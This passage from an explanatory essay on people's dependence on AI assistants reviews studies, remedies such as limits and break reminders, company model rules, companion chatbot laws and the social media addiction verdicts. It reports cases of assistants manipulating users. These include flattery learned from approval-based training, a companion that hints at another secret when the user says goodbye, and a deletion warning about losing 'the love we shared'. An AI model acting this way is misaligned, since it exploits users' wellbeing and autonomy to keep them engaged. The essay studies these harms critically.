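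High ratings can't distinguish these cases, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Claude's users rated potentially disempowering conversations highly, which may mean that short-term preferences are a poor guide for training, or that people have a lasting wish to let someone else decide. A man who hates choosing between flats could still be happy years later that Claude chose for him.

People can know about a cost without accepting it. The chess students knew they relied on AI too much, and a student who discounts the future steeply may accept the cost on the night an essay is due but regret it by the exam. A better test would let people live with and without the assistant, then ask which they would choose and see whether they keep to that choice.

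Zhao and colleagues' experiment comes close to this. Two weeks after it ended, people who had gone without AI for two weeks felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure, and said they were using AI less. We would expect this if they had discovered a cost they regretted, but the records of their use don't confirm that they cut down. The study also excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, a group that probably includes some of the people who benefit most from it and may include some of the most dependent.

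Regret seems most likely among school students, because the main purpose of homework is to learn from doing it. The Chinese students who used AI saved about 19 minutes on each assignment. For those who wanted to go to college, the entrance exam alone would decide where they could study, and few of them would knowingly have given up a large part of their score to save that time.

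## What reduces dependence

Different explanations of heavy use predict that different remedies will work. If flattery learned in training brings people back, retraining the assistant should reduce their use. If people are giving in to temptation, limits they set in advance should help even when the assistant stays the same. If they are lonely, time with friends should help more than retraining or limits. A successful remedy is still imperfect evidence about causes, because it may reduce use without acting on what caused it.

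### Later ratings

Developers could collect ratings after users know how the advice turned out, instead of seconds after they read it. In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, users felt much less regret when the chatbot had been trained on simulated outcomes, though nobody used it long enough to become dependent.

Social media companies have sometimes benefited from measuring results over a longer period. Facebook's test of looser quality controls raised activity after a month but lowered it after two years. However, a compulsive habit would also raise activity, so to detect dependence, an AI assistant's developer would have to ask users something like whether they wish they had used it less over the past month.

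Answers to such a question are slow to arrive and noisy. Suppose 20% of users say yes, and a new version of the assistant would raise that to 21%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer needs about 25,600 answers for each version. If one user in twenty answers, the developer has to give each version to about half a million people and wait a month. A company with a billion users can run tests this large, but it gets only a handful of results each time, far too few to train on.

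Late survey answers are therefore more useful for comparing finished models than for scoring individual replies. If the developer randomly assigns one group of users a warm version for the whole month and another group a plain one, it doesn't need to know which reply caused a user's regret. It learns only which version people regretted using more, but it can then adjust how much weight it gives the scores it collects sooner. The survey would also have to reach people who have stopped using the app, who wouldn't see a question inside it. No company seems to have published a trial of an assistant trained on such answers, so we don't know whether this training would reduce dependence.

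### Limits and break reminders

If present bias explains heavy use, many people should want limits. Most participants in the social media experiment did, but there seems to be no equivalent trial for AI assistants. Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up assistants completely, so their study can't show whether those people would have chosen a limit themselves. Researchers could offer ChatGPT users a daily limit that takes effect the next day, then see how many set one and still want it a month later. Low take-up would be only weak evidence against present bias, because people who overestimate their willpower don't set limits either.

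Companies have mostly offered break reminders instead. OpenAI added them to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. A reminder can help someone who has lost track of time, but it does little for someone who knows it is late, wants to stop and keeps typing. So if reminders alone sharply reduced use, most of the excess use was probably due to inattention rather than loss of control.

Targeting long sessions may also be a mistake. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, young adults who felt dependent reported using chatbots several times a day. Someone who opens an app thirty times a day for ten minutes each time uses it for five hours, but she would never see a reminder that appears after three hours of continuous use. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at parting grew even though the daily conversations were short.

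Some reminders also state that the chatbot isn't human. The Reddit study recommends this, according to UBC, and Karen Shen says some users don't know that chatbots aren't real. But one user in the study already knew, and wondered why humanity had refused them "the kindness that a robot was offering me".

When users try to delete their accounts, Character.AI warns them that they will lose "the love we shared". Removing this warning might help people who have already decided to quit, though it wouldn't change how the model behaves in conversation. The company could test this by hiding the warning from a random half of these users and counting how many in each group leave and how many come back.

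### Less personal replies

In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people became less attached to cold, less personal versions of an assistant and found them just as helpful. This supports the link between how a model behaves and how attached people become to it. But the cold versions didn't improve anyone's emotional or social health, so the trial doesn't show that making assistants less personal reduces harm.

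Making an existing assistant colder may hurt people who are already attached to it, as the reactions to changes in Replika and ChatGPT suggest. A company could start with new users, who aren't attached to it yet. If it randomly assigned each of them a warm or cold version, it could also learn which group came back more often without being paid, something Kirk and colleagues couldn't test.

### Payment and company

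Some clinics treat drug addiction by giving people vouchers or prizes when a urine test shows they have stayed off the drug. *Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment* (Ginley, Pfund et al., 2021) pooled 23 trials and found that people who had received these rewards still had 22% higher odds of abstinence than people given other treatments, typically about six months after the rewards ended. If 30% of people in the comparison groups were abstinent by then, about 34% of those who got rewards would be.

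Payment also gets people to stop using assistants, at least for a while. Zhao and colleagues paid people to go two weeks without AI. Most of those who finished the two weeks complied, but ChatGPT records showed no clear drop in use afterwards. Perhaps they had little habit to break, since most used ChatGPT for work and weren't seeking treatment. People respond to money whether or not they are addicted, so what they do after the payments end is more informative than whether they stop while being paid.

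Offering an alternative is a better test of whether people lack company. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Venniro, Zhang and colleagues trained rats to press one lever for heroin or methamphetamine and another to open a door to a second rat. Given a choice, the rats nearly always chose company, even those that met the researchers' criteria for addiction. They went back to the drug when the researchers delayed the company or punished them for choosing it.

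Someone who discounts the future steeply may turn to a chatbot that answers at once instead of a friend who might answer tomorrow, even if she values her friend more. Helping her find friends might not be enough if they are rarely free. But friends who are available should replace a companion chatbot more easily than they replace a drug like heroin, because the chatbot imitates company.

Users' accounts fit this view. Some people in the Reddit study cut back by writing, drawing, gaming or taking up other hobbies, and UBC reports that real-world relationships helped most for those who had become attached to a chatbot. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes users who quit after noticing harm, though some remained distressed. These accounts come from people who chose to post, and new friendships may have been a result of recovery rather than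 its cause.

### What companies tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules against encouraging dependence. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, models should support users' ties with other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, a programmer who asks for working code may not want a lesson in writing it.

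Anthropic's standard separates the accountant who never wants to write another letter from the trainee who will regret not learning to check contracts. It is harder to apply to someone like Carroll and colleagues' Alice, who would now endorse her bad diet on reflection because the assistant soothed her worries.

Rules like these matter only if training and testing enforce them. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 followed its rules on emotional reliance in 97% of deliberately difficult test conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version. Automatic graders scored the replies, and the tests did not measure effects on users. A person can become dependent even on an assistant that follows every rule, because it is always available.

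The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users, but only 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. If those users write as many messages as everyone else, about a fifth of their messages show such signs, and the share is smaller if they write more. Tests limited to emotional conversations may therefore miss much of what makes these people return. OpenAI could check whether the 0.15% figure falls when it updates the model.

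### Laws on companion chatbots

California passed one of the first American laws on companion chatbots in October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also give a reminder at least every three hours of continuing use that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must also send the state annual reports about suicide prevention, but these needn't cover heavy use or dependence.

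An earlier version of the bill drew directly on addiction research. An analysis for the California Legislature (2025) describes a July 2025 draft that required companies to take reasonable steps against emotionally manipulative ways of maximising engagement. According to a second California Legislature analysis, companies would have had to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging users to engage more. Neither requirement is in the final law.

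The rule on unpredictable rewards would have been hard to apply. An assistant that praised every idea would have complied, while an ordinary chatbot whose answers vary in quality might not have. The rule on encouraging engagement looks more useful, because it would probably have covered a companion that hints at one more secret when the user says goodbye. But both rules covered only how chatbots behave, so a developer could still have used return visits as a reward in training.

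An analysis written for the California Legislature of a bill called AB 1064 cites Williams and colleagues' training experiments with simulated users. The bill was stricter than SB 243, and child-safety advocates argued that it would protect children better, but Governor Gavin Newsom didn't sign it (CalMatters, 2025).

In September 2026 California went further, passing laws that include limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Wiener (2026), in *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*, asks whether the new laws will work. A limit should help a child who wants to stop and can't more than a reminder would, unless she can start another session.

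New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to notify users of all ages that the companion isn't human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The draft also barred companies from making addiction or dependence a design goal, but that ban might not cover a company that trained its assistant on user approval and caused dependence as a by-product.

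### What the social media verdicts decided

American courts have meanwhile started to rule on whether social media companies are liable for designs that keep young people using their products:

| Case | Outcome in 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One user against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury found negligence and failure to warn; $6 million | Both companies appealed |
| New Mexico against Meta | Jury penalty of $375 million; judge ordered another $567 million and changes to the platforms | Meta said it would appeal |
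| States against Meta | Settlement of up to $17 billion, with limits on teenagers' use | Meta admitted no wrongdoing |
| Two users against Meta and Snap, Los Angeles | Both companies settled during jury selection | No verdict |

The first case concerned a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) reports that the judge told jurors not to consider the content of the posts and videos she had seen, because Section 230, a federal law, protects companies from liability for what their users post. Ten of the twelve jurors consistently sided with her, and the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. In June, the judge refused to order a new trial. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News'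 *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

The jury only had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the woman's harm, not that social media addiction is a recognised disorder or that social media was the main cause of her problems. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life, and YouTube said she had averaged about a minute a day on its endless feed of short videos. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the idea of addiction behind such verdicts, and that lawyers had relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as design defects. The verdict concerns one person, so it is poor evidence about how often these designs cause addiction. But a company can be liable for a dangerous design even if most users are unharmed, just as a shop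 can be liable for a dangerous staircase.

A New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated consumer protection law 75,000 times, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation. A judge then ruled in August that its platforms were a public nuisance. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) lists five years of court-supervised changes, including time limits and no overnight push notifications for under-18s. Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026) adds that the order requires safeguards for AI chatbots. The judge compared the platforms' effects to factory pollution because they also burden families, schools, hospitals and police, which is reasoning that doesn't depend on whether any user is addicted.

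The largest case, against Meta, settled eight days after its trial began. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the limit will fall to one hour. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and MLex (2026) reports that the other $5 billion also depends on whether rivals make the changes. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, notes that some critics doubt a court could constitutionally have imposed the terms Meta accepted.

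Researchers could also use the settlement to test whether limits weaken habits, because the default limit ends when a user turns 18. If the limit has weakened the habit, new 18-year-olds should use Instagram less than 18-year-olds did before the settlement. If their use immediately returns to that level, the limit probably restrained them without changing what they wanted. Researchers would have to account for parents who lifted the limit and for teenagers who spent the saved time on TikTok or with a chatbot.

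The second Los Angeles trial would have examined endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, a Snapchat feature that counts how many days in a row two friends have exchanged messages. Meta settled on 30 October, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap settled three days later.

These cases were mainly about social media, and suits over AI assistants may go differently. An assistant's words come from the company's own model, so the company may find it harder to use Section 230 to defend flattery or a plea not to leave. A plaintiff would still have to show that the company's choices, such as weighting return visits heavily, contributed to her harm. Her lawyers would probably ask for training records that companies have so far kept private.
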